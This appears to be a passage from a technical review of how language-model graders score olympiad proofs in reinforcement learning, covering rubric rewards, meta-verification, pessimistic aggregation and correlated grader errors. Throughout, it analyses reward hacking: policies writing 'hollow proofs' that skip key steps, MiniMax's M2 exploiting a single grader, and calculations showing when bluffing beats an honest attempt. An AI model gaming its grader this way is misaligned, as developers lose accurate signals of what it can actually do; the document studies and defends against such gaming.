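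The coarser scale also loses little information on average. Luong and colleagues calculate that a perfect grader restricted to the four values would differ from human marks by 3.9% on their set of 1,000 graded proofs, or about a quarter of a point out of seven. The loss is larger for a proof worth 3 points, which must be scored 1 or 6.

The levels do not remove grading errors. The automatic grader's average scores for 14 models had a correlation with the human averages of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But averaging hides errors on individual proofs, and Luong and colleagues report that the grader tends to score too high. In one of their examples of an error it can miss, a solution concludes that B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C.

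### Schemes that target unjustified jumps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of a scheme designed to catch missing arguments, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They used problems with final answers, so the test does not cover a proof-writing model. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to produce correct answers, and then examined how it reached them.

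Many correct answers came from unsound reasoning. One problem was to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a given equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for n = 1 and, after a miscalculation, claimed there were no other solutions. Mang and colleagues call the sudden appearance of a correct result a miracle step.

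Four annotators helped identify five other kinds of unsound solution. Some solutions drew a general rule from a few cases, assumed something without proof, or ignored a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Others contained an error that did not affect the answer, or reached the correct answer by coincidence. The researchers' example of coincidence is crossing out both sixes in 16/64, which gives the correct value, 1/4.

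The researchers suspected that miracle steps often come from memory. They had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. When proving a theorem, the policy does not even need to remember the result, because the question states it.

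To penalise such jumps, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a separate marking scheme for each problem. They told it to write criteria that accept any valid method and target the known faults, such as failing to check the conditions of an operation, testing examples instead of proving a general claim, and not linking each step to the next. They dropped problems for which Gemini's own solution disagreed with the reference answer.

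Gemini then used the schemes to score solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter grader to reproduce its scores. This grader detected unsound solutions better than the two alternatives they tested, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, of 0.69. A model given only a general list of the faults scored 0.55, and one that rated individual steps scored 0.38. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the new grader gave full marks were unsound.

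The main experiment compared two policies trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One earned a reward for a correct final answer, and the other earned the 0 to 10 score for its whole solution. The researchers then drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and had Gemini check them. Gemini judged that at least one solution had both a correct answer and sound reasoning on 26.7% of problems for the answer-only policy and 62.6% for the whole-solution policy. With so many attempts, these figures measure what each policy can occasionally do, not how reliable its typical solution is.

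The mix of faults also changed.

| Fault in a solution with a correct answer | Answer-only reward | Marking-scheme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored condition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, which suggests that a marking scheme can discourage a policy from skipping the argument. Harmless errors became more common, perhaps because the policy wrote longer solutions with more places to make them. Mang and colleagues found that longer solutions were less likely to be sound, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

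The evaluation was not fully independent of the reward, though. Gemini wrote the schemes, supplied the scores used to train the grader and judged the final solutions, so the policy could have learned to write what Gemini accepts. A comparison with human annotators reduces this concern, since Gemini's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.90 and did not favor the new policy's solutions. The researchers also note that they never compared the schemes with direct scoring by Gemini, so they cannot separate the benefit of the schemes from the benefit of a strong teacher.

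### Removing criteria at random

A fixed scheme lets the policy earn points for the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by leaving out a random part of each scheme when calculating the reward. The selection changes at each step, but within a step all attempts at a question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

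One study trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger independent one. With all the criteria in use, the largest model's medical score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

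Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger grader's score for the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and 60% did slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts also did worse than leaving the scheme unchanged, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

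Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same feature and the software drops each with probability 0.5, it drops all three in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

They did not test the method on proofs, where it may work poorly. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it would not change the two-squares scheme, which has only three. Without that minimum, it would sometimes drop the pigeonhole step, the only criterion that distinguishes a complete proof from a hollow one. A developer could prevent the method from dropping that critical step, but the policy would then be graded on it by the same criterion every time.

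### Attacking a scheme before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In separate roles, the same model then confirms the defect and revises the scheme. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses credit and the model finds, in a final review, that the other valid criteria are intact. This cycle repeats up to seven times.

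The researchers tested the schemes by using them to choose the better of two answers. Across nine test sets, accuracy averaged 77.1% with the repaired schemes, compared with 70.1% with schemes written in one attempt and 74.0% with the best competing method. On the two mathematical sets, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 83.3% and from 77.6% to 86.2%. These tests did not involve marking proofs. The training experiments used 2,000 general chat queries, and the new schemes gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

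The method would be easy to adapt to proofs, with hollow proofs as the attacks. If the sentence that asserts the pigeonhole step earned full marks, the repaired scheme could require the pairs and the count. But it is important to confirm each defect by writing a bad answer that exploits it. When *Rubric Armor* relied on suspected defects without doing this, average accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one test set, the repaired schemes did worse than the unrepaired ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the repairs had begun to penalise valid answers.

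*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an attacker can exploit marking schemes written by language models. Each of its 169 tasks demands a definite conclusion that the supplied evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, which the evidence doesn't give. One model-written scheme equated the lack of prevention trials with a probability of 0.0% and gave full credit for that figure. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

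On 150 of the tasks, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the schemes, depending on which of eleven models wrote the schemes. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Schemes written directly from a list of permitted and forbidden claims were not exploited on any of these 45 tasks. But the measured rate depends heavily on which model decides whether an answer breaks the rules. For the same 45 attacks, the rate was 33% with one model and 76% with another.

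None of these tasks involves a proof. The nearest parallel is the floor-tiling problem in MiniMax's training data, where only a guess could earn full marks. The results also suggest giving the scheme writer an explicit list of what does not count as proof, because a general instruction worked less well. When Qin and colleagues told three models to write schemes that reward faithful use of the evidence, attackers still exploited 22%, 36% and 49% of the difficult tasks.

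### Valid proofs by another route

The more precisely a scheme describes the expected argument, the more likely it is to underrate a different one. The two-squares theorem also has a proof that uses Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1. Like ordinary whole numbers, they factor into primes in essentially one way. Since p divides x² + 1 = (x + i)(x − i) but divides neither factor, p is not a Gaussian prime. It therefore has a proper factor a + bi. Then a² + b² divides p² but is neither 1 nor p², so a² + b² = p.

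This proof is complete but never uses the pigeonhole principle. A grader that applied the three-part scheme literally would give it 2 points for x and 1 for the conclusion, and the cap would lower the total to 2. If it were grouped with two honest partial proofs and a complete pigeonhole proof, the four scores would be 2, 2, 2 and 7. The correct Gaussian proof would get an advantage of −0.58, so training would discourage it.

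Luong and colleagues report a case in which a model solved one of their problems by a method that neither the reference solution nor the grading guidelines covered. Its key lemma omitted a necessary condition but was easy to prove once that condition was added. The human marker gave the solution 6 points, while the automatic grader marked the whole solution as wrong.

They add that a human contestant's solution rarely falls completely outside an olympiad scheme, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. A policy that samples many proofs may find unusual methods more often. Mang and colleagues similarly warn that a fixed grader may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the policy improves.

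Ma and colleagues' schemes list separate checkpoints for each known solution. More general wording can also cover unknown solutions, for example by requiring a complete argument from the existence of x to a² + b² = p. But it gives the grader fewer specific things to look for, which may make a hollow proof easier to accept. Ma and colleagues found that literal instructions made Gemini-2.5-Pro more accurate and o3 less accurate, so the best wording may depend on the grader. After revising a scheme, a developer could re-mark known valid proofs that use different methods and reject the revision if it lowers any of their scores.

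### Leaving enough partial credit to learn from

A strict scheme can also hide progress. Under the cap of 2, a proof that sets up the pairs and counts them correctly, but never finds the shared remainder, scores the same as one that stops after finding x. If the group contains only these two kinds of proof, the policy learns nothing from it.

Raising the cap to 3 would allow one point for the count, but the unsure grader could then give the hollow proof 3, the same score as the proof that made real progress with the count. Taking one point off for the unsupported claim would bring the hollow proof down to 2, the same as the honest proof that stopped at x. The proof with the count would then score highest of the three, provided the grader recognised the pigeonhole sentence as an unsupported claim.

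## Can a grader be trained to find real errors?

Developers can train a grader to reject more wrong proofs and to give better reasons for its scores. There is much less evidence that training removes the weaknesses a policy would exploit. The obvious method is to collect proofs with expert scores and reward the grader for predicting them, but it can predict a score correctly without finding the error in the proof.

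### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Suppose an expert gives 0 to the hollow proof of the two-squares theorem because it never carries out the pigeonhole argument. One grader gives 0 for the same reason, while another gives 0 for a supposed error in the derivation of x, which is actually correct. If the reward depends only on the score, both graders receive full reward.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar case from short-answer mathematics. The problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The answer is 48, but a model answered 54. An untrained grader rightly rejected the solution, but in its explanation it endorsed the solution's logic for the case where all three sums are odd. That case can't occur, because the three sums add up to 2(a + b +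 c), which is even.

A grader that gives a flawed proof the correct score for a bad reason may be reacting to something other than the error, such as clumsy wording. A policy can then raise its score by fixing the wording while leaving the gap in the proof.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the grader's criticisms

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this when they trained the grader for DeepSeekMath-V2. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the grader earned

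R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the grader's. An exact match earns 1, a miss by one level earns 0.5, and mistaking a worthless proof for a complete one earns 0. The software multiplies this by a format reward, which is 0 if the analysis or the score is not in the required form and 1 otherwise.

With this reward, the grader could invent errors in a flawed proof and still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a model called a meta-verifier to predict the ratings. Meta-verification means checking whether the errors that a grader reports are really in the proof and justify its score. The grader's reward became

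R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the three parts are multiplied, an analysis rated 0 earns nothing, even if the score is right. The grader that blamed the derivation of x would now get 0, provided the meta-verifier noticed the mistake.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had just trained on that model's ratings. Part of the rise could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates, just as a policy can learn to write proofs that its grader overrates. (*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly uses one meta-verification prompt both to reward graders in training and to evaluate them.)

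The accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same. This matters for gaming because the policy earns its reward from the proof's score, regardless of the explanation. Meta-verification also targets invented errors, which mostly lower the scores of good proofs, while a hollow proof benefits when the grader misses an error. The comparison with the expert's score is the part of the grader's reward that penalises missed errors.

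### Paying the policy to judge its own proof

Meta-verification has another use in DeepSeekMath-V2, which is to correct the policy's overconfidence about its own proofs. Shao and colleagues made the policy write a self-assessment after each proof, ending with its own score s′, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, and R_meta is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. If the proof or the self-assessment breaks the required format, the total is 0, even if the proof is otherwise perfect.

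The table shows the possible rewards when all scores are 0 or 1. "Up to" means that the meta-verifier must also approve the self-assessment.

| Proof | Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | up to 1 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | up to 1 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 | up to 0.24 |

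The self-assessment term rewards agreement with the grader, which is the same as honesty only when the grader is right. If the grader finds the flaw in a wrong proof, admitting the flaw scores 0.24 and claiming the proof is correct scores 0. If the grader misses the flaw, admitting it scores 0.76 and the false claim can score 1. A policy can also score 0.24 by calling its own correct proof wrong if the grader has also judged it wrong.

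Let q again be the probability that the grader accepts a hollow proof, and suppose the meta-verifier approves any self-assessment that matches the grader's score. Claiming that the proof is correct adds 0.24q to the expected reward, while admitting the gap adds 0.24(1 − q). Admitting the gap adds more when q is below 1/2, so the term should discourage false claims if the grader is reasonably good.

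It doesn't remove the reason to write the hollow proof. A hollow proof followed by an honest admission has an expected reward of

0.76q + 0.24(1 − q) = 0.24 + 0.52q

An openly incomplete proof with the same admission earns 0.24. The hollow proof earns more whenever q is above 0, because the grader scores the proof separately from the admission.

The term also affects groups in which every proof fails. If only one of four failed attempts includes a statement that its proof fails, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. The policy then gets a learning signal from a problem it can't solve. But the update applies to the whole response, so it reinforces the failed proof along with the honest assessment.

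It is unclear how much the self-assessment reward contributes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. The policy still improved on 133 proof problems that GPT-5.5 graded. They don't compare their version of the reward with DeepSeek's, so their result shows only that a policy can improve without rewarding self-assessment.

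### Retraining the grader on new proofs

As a policy improves, its errors become harder to find, and a grader trained on older proofs may miss them. Shao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the grader and training the policy. In each iteration, they trained the grader first, then initialized the policy with the grader's weights. From the second iteration on, the grader started from a model trained both to grade proofs and to write them.

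The new proofs needed scores before the grader could learn from them. At first, experts provided these with help from the grader's analyses. Shao and colleagues later automated the process:

1. The grader analyses each proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no error at all, it gets 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or are dropped.

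This procedure fully replaced human scoring in the last two iterations. Shao and colleagues say that its scores agreed well with experts' in quality checks, but they give no figure.

Repeated analysis works well against occasional oversights. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a gap and the analyses are independent, the chance that 32 of them all miss it is 0.9^32, or about 3%. But if the grader notices a certain kind of gap only once in a thousand analyses, the chance that all 32 miss it is about 97%. When they all miss it, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next grader learns to accept it.

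The meta-verifier can cause the same mistake. Suppose one analysis of the hollow two-squares proof points out the missing pigeonhole argument, but the meta-verifier marks the sentence as sufficient. If the checks confirm no other error, the proof again gets 1. Nothing outside the system looks for errors that the analyses leave unreported.

Experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions, as well as its proofs for the IMO-ProofBench test. For each competition problem, a long search revised candidate proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or the search reached its limit. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, which suggests that unanimous approval was a good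 sign of correctness on these problems. This is weaker evidence about the reliability of single scores during training.

DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs for 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 31 problems used to test repeated revision. The model had trained on scores from this grader or its predecessors, and its competitors had not. Some of DeepSeek's lead on the in-house problems could therefore come from proofs that the grader overrates.

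### MiniMax's Verifier Expert

For MiniMax's M3 model, Chen and colleagues trained a grader, the Verifier Expert, mainly to find errors. The grader must write a step-by-step assessment and list the errors before choosing one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors or fundamentally wrong. They avoided training it to predict a score from 0 to 7 because a model can learn which kinds of text tend to score well without being able to locate a proof's errors.

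The reward is

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

To calculate the first part, another language model compares the grader's list of errors with a reference list. The grader gets half the credit for locating an error at the right step and half for describing the right kind of failure. The verdict part is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a verdict one level away and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference list for the hollow two-squares proof contains only the missing pigeonhole argument. A grader that wrongly flags the derivation of x but gives the right verdict earns 0.3. One that flags the pigeonhole sentence but labels it a calculation error earns 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. DeepSeek's multiplicative reward could give the first analysis 0, so it penalizes invented errors more heavily.

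The reference lists are a weakness because they come from the frozen group of graders that served as M3's proof reward. For each proof, MiniMax kept the criticism from the grader that gave the lowest score. This produces a lot of training data without new human work, but it rewards the Verifier Expert for agreeing with that criticism. The Verifier Expert gets credit for repeating an error the grader invented, while a real gap that the grader missed has no match in the reference list. DeepSeek's meta-verifier at least compares each criticism with the proof.

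### ProofVerifier and the tendency to accept

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier* (which first appeared in February 2026 as *Proof-RM*), trained graders on pass/fail verdicts and focused mostly on making the proofs varied. Their training set has 20,904 examples, each with a problem, a proof and a verdict. Some proofs are reworded reference solutions, and some are new attempts. For others, the researchers hid key steps of a reference solution and had a model fill them in. These last proofs can closely resemble hollow proofs, with correct text around an unjustified step.

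Three language models gave five verdicts per proof in total, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then had people check a small sample from each of 30 combinations of problem source, writing method and model. They accepted 18 combinations, in which human and model verdicts agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The checks took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for marking everything by hand.

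If the same agreement rate held across the training set, about 1,200 of its verdicts would be wrong. The unanimity rule also drops a hollow proof if only some of the five judgements identify the gap, and marks it as correct if none do. The errors in the training set are therefore mostly ones that existing models already find reliably.

Yang and colleagues found that their graders tended to accept proofs early in training. Acceptances were usually short, while rejections had to explain where the proof failed. The usual training method averages over each response, so each token in a 500-token acceptance gets ten times the weight of a token in a 5,000-token rejection. Training therefore strongly reinforced quick acceptances that happened to be right. Giving every token equal weight instead led to long, repetitive analyses. Mixing the two methods kept response length stable.

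The training also used another model to withhold rewards for garbled or repetitive reasoning. That model was told not to check the mathematics, so a grader could still earn full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even if the error it cited was invented.

Training raised the accuracy of the largest grader, which has 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs with human verdicts. GPT-5-mini, which had helped to label the training data, reached 74.6%. On a separate collection of proofs from other researchers, training raised the grader's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.3%. A grader trained on model-written verdicts can thus be more accurate than at least some of the models that wrote them.

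### Better graders or stricter ones?

A trained grader may reject more wrong proofs only because it rejects more proofs of every kind. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of Nemotron on proof-writing and grading examples, including 236,360 analyses of proofs and 52,016 meta-verification examples. They compared it with the general version on 300 difficult proofs. A proof counted as accepted only if the same model gave it full marks in all eight judgements. They used a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to determine which proofs were correct.

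| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General version | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained version | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The trained version accepted far fewer wrong proofs but rejected three times as many correct ones. That may be a good trade in a search, where the system can keep revising a rejected proof, but the cost is higher in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they shrink the learning signal by a factor of

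J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

This gives 0.46 for the general version and 0.26 for the trained one. On that measure, the stricter grader would be the worse reward.

The calculation no longer applies if the errors follow patterns in the text that a policy can learn to reproduce, and you can't tell from either rate in the table whether they do.

### Training the policy and the grader together

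Retraining the grader alongside the policy could remove such patterns as they appear. Much of the published work on this uses problems with short answers. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model solves a problem, judges its own solution and earns a reward for each. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own solutions could improve its answers about as much as training it to solve problems.

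In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve problems, which raised its share of correct answers from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its accuracy at judging the steps of proofs rose only from 48.2% to 48.3%. A model that gets better at solving problems may therefore need separate training to judge proofs.

When a problem has a known short answer, that answer can be used to check both the model's solution and its assessment of that solution. For most new proofs, both checks depend on the grader's judgment. If the policy and the grader come to share a mistake, the proof score and the self-assessment score can rise together even though the proofs contain that mistake.

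In a prover-verifier game, a "helpful" model is trained to write correct solutions that a grader accepts, and a "sneaky" model is trained to write wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The grader then retrains on both kinds of solution before the next round. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduced an earlier version of this game on tasks other than olympiad proofs. By the fourth round, the sneaky model could no longer match the helpful model's scores from the grader. But the helpful model's accuracy started to fall after some training, as it had in the original experiment.

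A similar game for proofs could generate hollow proofs and train the grader to reject them. But the game relies on known answers, and it is hard to know which proofs are wrong. Deleting the critical step from a correct proof would supply some reliable examples, though a policy could still learn other ways to hide a gap.

DeepSeekMath-V2's alternating iterations come closest to joint training on proofs. MiniMax trained its proof writer and grader separately and then merged them, so the two did not adapt to each other during training.

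### Errors that related graders share

Meta-verification works best when the meta-verifier detects what the grader misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one model learned both grading and meta-verification, and the policy started from the same weights. The grader, meta-verifier and policy may therefore all accept the same gaps in a proof.

Related graders can make the same mistake. Three versions of Nemotron graded one proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times, even though it relied on a false claim that the columns of an arrangement could be permuted without changing the problem. The jury of models from other companies gave it 0, and a counterexample confirmed that the proof's conclusion was wrong.

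A jury of models from other companies does not always correct a grader's errors. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' system officially scored 30 points out of 42, but its internal graders and the outside jury both estimated about 32. This small overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" of model-based grading.

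### Labels from a proof checker

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their training labels from Lean, a proof-checking program. A model wrote each step of a proof in ordinary language and in Lean code, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checked the steps in order. The first step that failed, and every step after it, counted as wrong. The researchers used another model to try to filter out cases where the code was faulty but the mathematics was sound.

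The resulting dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The most common first error was an unjustified assumption, which is also the typical fault of a hollow proof. The trained grader reads only the ordinary-language version of each proof, so it can grade proofs that have no Lean code.

Training with Lean raised a four-billion-parameter grader's balanced accuracy on human-marked olympiad proofs from 53.8% to 66.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The same training on PRM800K, an older set of human-labelled solutions to short-answer problems, reached only 57.0%. The Lean-trained grader was still only slightly better than chance at choosing a correct proof from 16 olympiad proofs, succeeding 35.9% of the time compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Claude Fable 5.1, a much larger model, reached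 85.4% balanced accuracy on the same set of proofs without this training.

The labels seem to err on the side of strictness. In one audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. In another, it reviewed 60 steps labelled as having one of the two most common kinds of mathematical error and considered 26 of them sound. Marking a sound step as wrong is safer for preventing gaming than accepting a flawed one, but it could teach a grader to reject valid arguments.

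Lean also checks only the code, not the prose. If a step reads "by the pigeonhole principle, suitable a and b exist", and the Lean code beside it contains the full argument, Lean would accept the step. The second model has to confirm that the prose and the code express the same mathematics, so whether the grader learned from the training set to accept that sentence would depend on this second check.

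## Does requiring several graders to agree keep bad proofs from scoring well?

Requiring agreement keeps some bad proofs from scoring well, but the benefit is limited because graders often make the same mistakes. For its M3 model, MiniMax had three graders score each proof and used the lowest score as the reward. This is a form of pessimistic aggregation, which means taking the lowest of several scores or accepting a proof only if every check accepts it. A hollow proof then scores well only if every grader overrates it. In its accounts of M3, MiniMax does not report how often that still happened.

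### The four layers of M3's reward

MiniMax designed the M3 reward after the M2 policy had learned to exploit a single grader. Chen and colleagues describe four layers, which run in order:

1. Code rules give zero to empty proofs, proofs over the length limit, text that loops through stock phrases, and outputs in which the policy never closed its hidden reasoning. These proofs never reach a grader.
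2. An outside language model rewrites each remaining proof in a neutral format. It strips out fixed openings, "Step" headings and "Verification" sections.
3. Three graders score the rewritten proof in parallel. Two use a marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without one.
4. The software takes the lowest of the three scores as the reward.

In their blog post, Chen and colleagues add that the three graders run on two different models, to reduce the risk that training drifts towards whatever one model tends to score highly. The third grader works without a marking scheme so that the policy can't score well just by matching the scheme's patterns.

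The paper explains twice which M2 pattern each layer targets, and the two explanations differ slightly.

| Layer | Target according to the main text | Target according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Code rules | Fixed templates, one grader's preferences | Growing length, fixed templates |
| Rewriting | Fixed templates, one grader's preferences | One grader's preferences |
| Three graders | Phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of an argument | The same |
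| Lowest score | False positives in general | The same |

Only the last two layers offer much protection against hollow proofs. A length limit would probably have missed the four hollow proofs that MiniMax published from the M2 run, because their visible text was only about 4,700 to 6,900 characters, while the average proof reached about 10,000 by the end of the run.

Chen and colleagues accept that this design underrates some good proofs. They argue that the policy can learn to reproduce a false positive, while a false negative usually affects only one proof among many. This is reasonable when a group contains several correct proofs. On a hard problem, the group may contain only one, and a low score for it removes the training signal most useful to the policy.

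### What agreement gains and loses

Suppose each of three graders passes 10% of bad proofs. If their errors are independent, all three pass a bad proof with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they always pass the same bad proofs, the probability is still 10%, the same as with one grader.

Requiring every grader to agree also rejects more good proofs. If each of three graders wrongly fails a good proof 10% of the time, again independently, the rule rejects 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of good proofs. Adding more checks raises this rate. With eight independent checks that each accept a good proof 95% of the time, the rule rejects 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

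A majority vote would do better on these assumptions.

| Rule | Bad proofs that pass | Good proofs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must accept | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 27.1% |

These errors reduce the learning signal to 94% of its full strength for the majority vote, 80% for one grader and 73% for unanimity, according to the formula in *Checking the Checkers*. Unanimity would be the worst of the three rules if errors were random.

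The argument for unanimity depends on graders making systematic errors. A proof that contains the expected keywords but lacks a necessary argument might mislead both graders that use a marking scheme, leaving only the third to notice the gap. A majority vote would pass this proof every time, and the policy could learn to write more like it. Taking the lowest score would keep the proof from passing.

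*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives some support for including a grader without a marking scheme. In one geometry example, the scheme awarded credit for proving that point M was the centre of a certain circle. A small grader without the scheme checked the proof claim by claim and found four errors in the steps needed to prove this, including a false claim that a quadrilateral was a rectangle. The paper suggests that a scheme can lead small graders to match phrases, such as the name of a theorem, instead of checking the argument.

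That evidence comes from case studies of small graders, and Ma and colleagues' graders were too lenient without a grading scheme or a reference solution. But when the lowest of three scores counts, a lenient grader does little harm, because it changes the result only when it scores a proof lower than the other two do.

### How often graders make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much graders' errors overlap. They asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared the answers with reference labels. The responses were not mathematical proofs.

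Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, n graders with average error correlation ρ carry as much statistical information as

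n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For three graders and ρ = 0.56, this is about 1.4.

Using models from different companies did not help much. In a larger comparison of six leading models, the correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. MiniMax's choice of two grader models may therefore protect less than it seems to.

Wrong reference labels could explain some of the overlap in the graders' errors, because every model that answers correctly when the label is wrong is counted as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker graders (five small open models, each with two sets of instructions). But accurate models make fewer real errors, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

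A simple model shows what a correlation of 0.56 could mean for proofs. Suppose the three graders give one shared verdict 56% of the time and judge independently otherwise, with the same 10% error rates as before. All three then pass a bad proof with probability

0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 0.1% = 5.6%

That is about half the rate for one grader and 56 times the rate for independent graders. By the same calculation, the rule rejects about 17% of good proofs.

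This difference could decide whether bluffing is the better strategy. In the two-squares example, suppose the policy has a 1% chance of completing the pigeonhole step. Independent graders accept a bluff 0.1% of the time, while an attempt succeeds and is accepted about 0.7% of the time, so attempting the step is better. With partly shared errors, these rates become 5.6% and 0.8%, and bluffing is again better.

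Weaker models might give more independent judgements. In the same study, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so giving each of them a veto would reject many good proofs.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors when two kinds of model marked work against a rubric, though again the work was not proofs. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. Possible causes included overly literal reading and unstated marking conventions, but the data could not distinguish between them.

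There is less direct evidence from proofs, but some examples suggest the same thing. All seven graders in the test by Gonzalez and colleagues missed the same circular argument. The graders differed on another proof, about planar graphs, which used a method that requires a connected graph but never assumed that the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 out of 1 without mentioning the omission, while GPT-5.2 Pro identified it.

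Taking the lowest score helps in such a case only if the grader that finds the error also gives a low score, and graders in this test often didn't.

### Checking one proof many times

A cheaper approach is to use one grader several times. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any check found a serious flaw. They reasoned that a model may find a subtle error in only a few of its attempts but seldom reports one that isn't there. A majority vote would discard those few correct objections, and in their test it brought almost no improvement.

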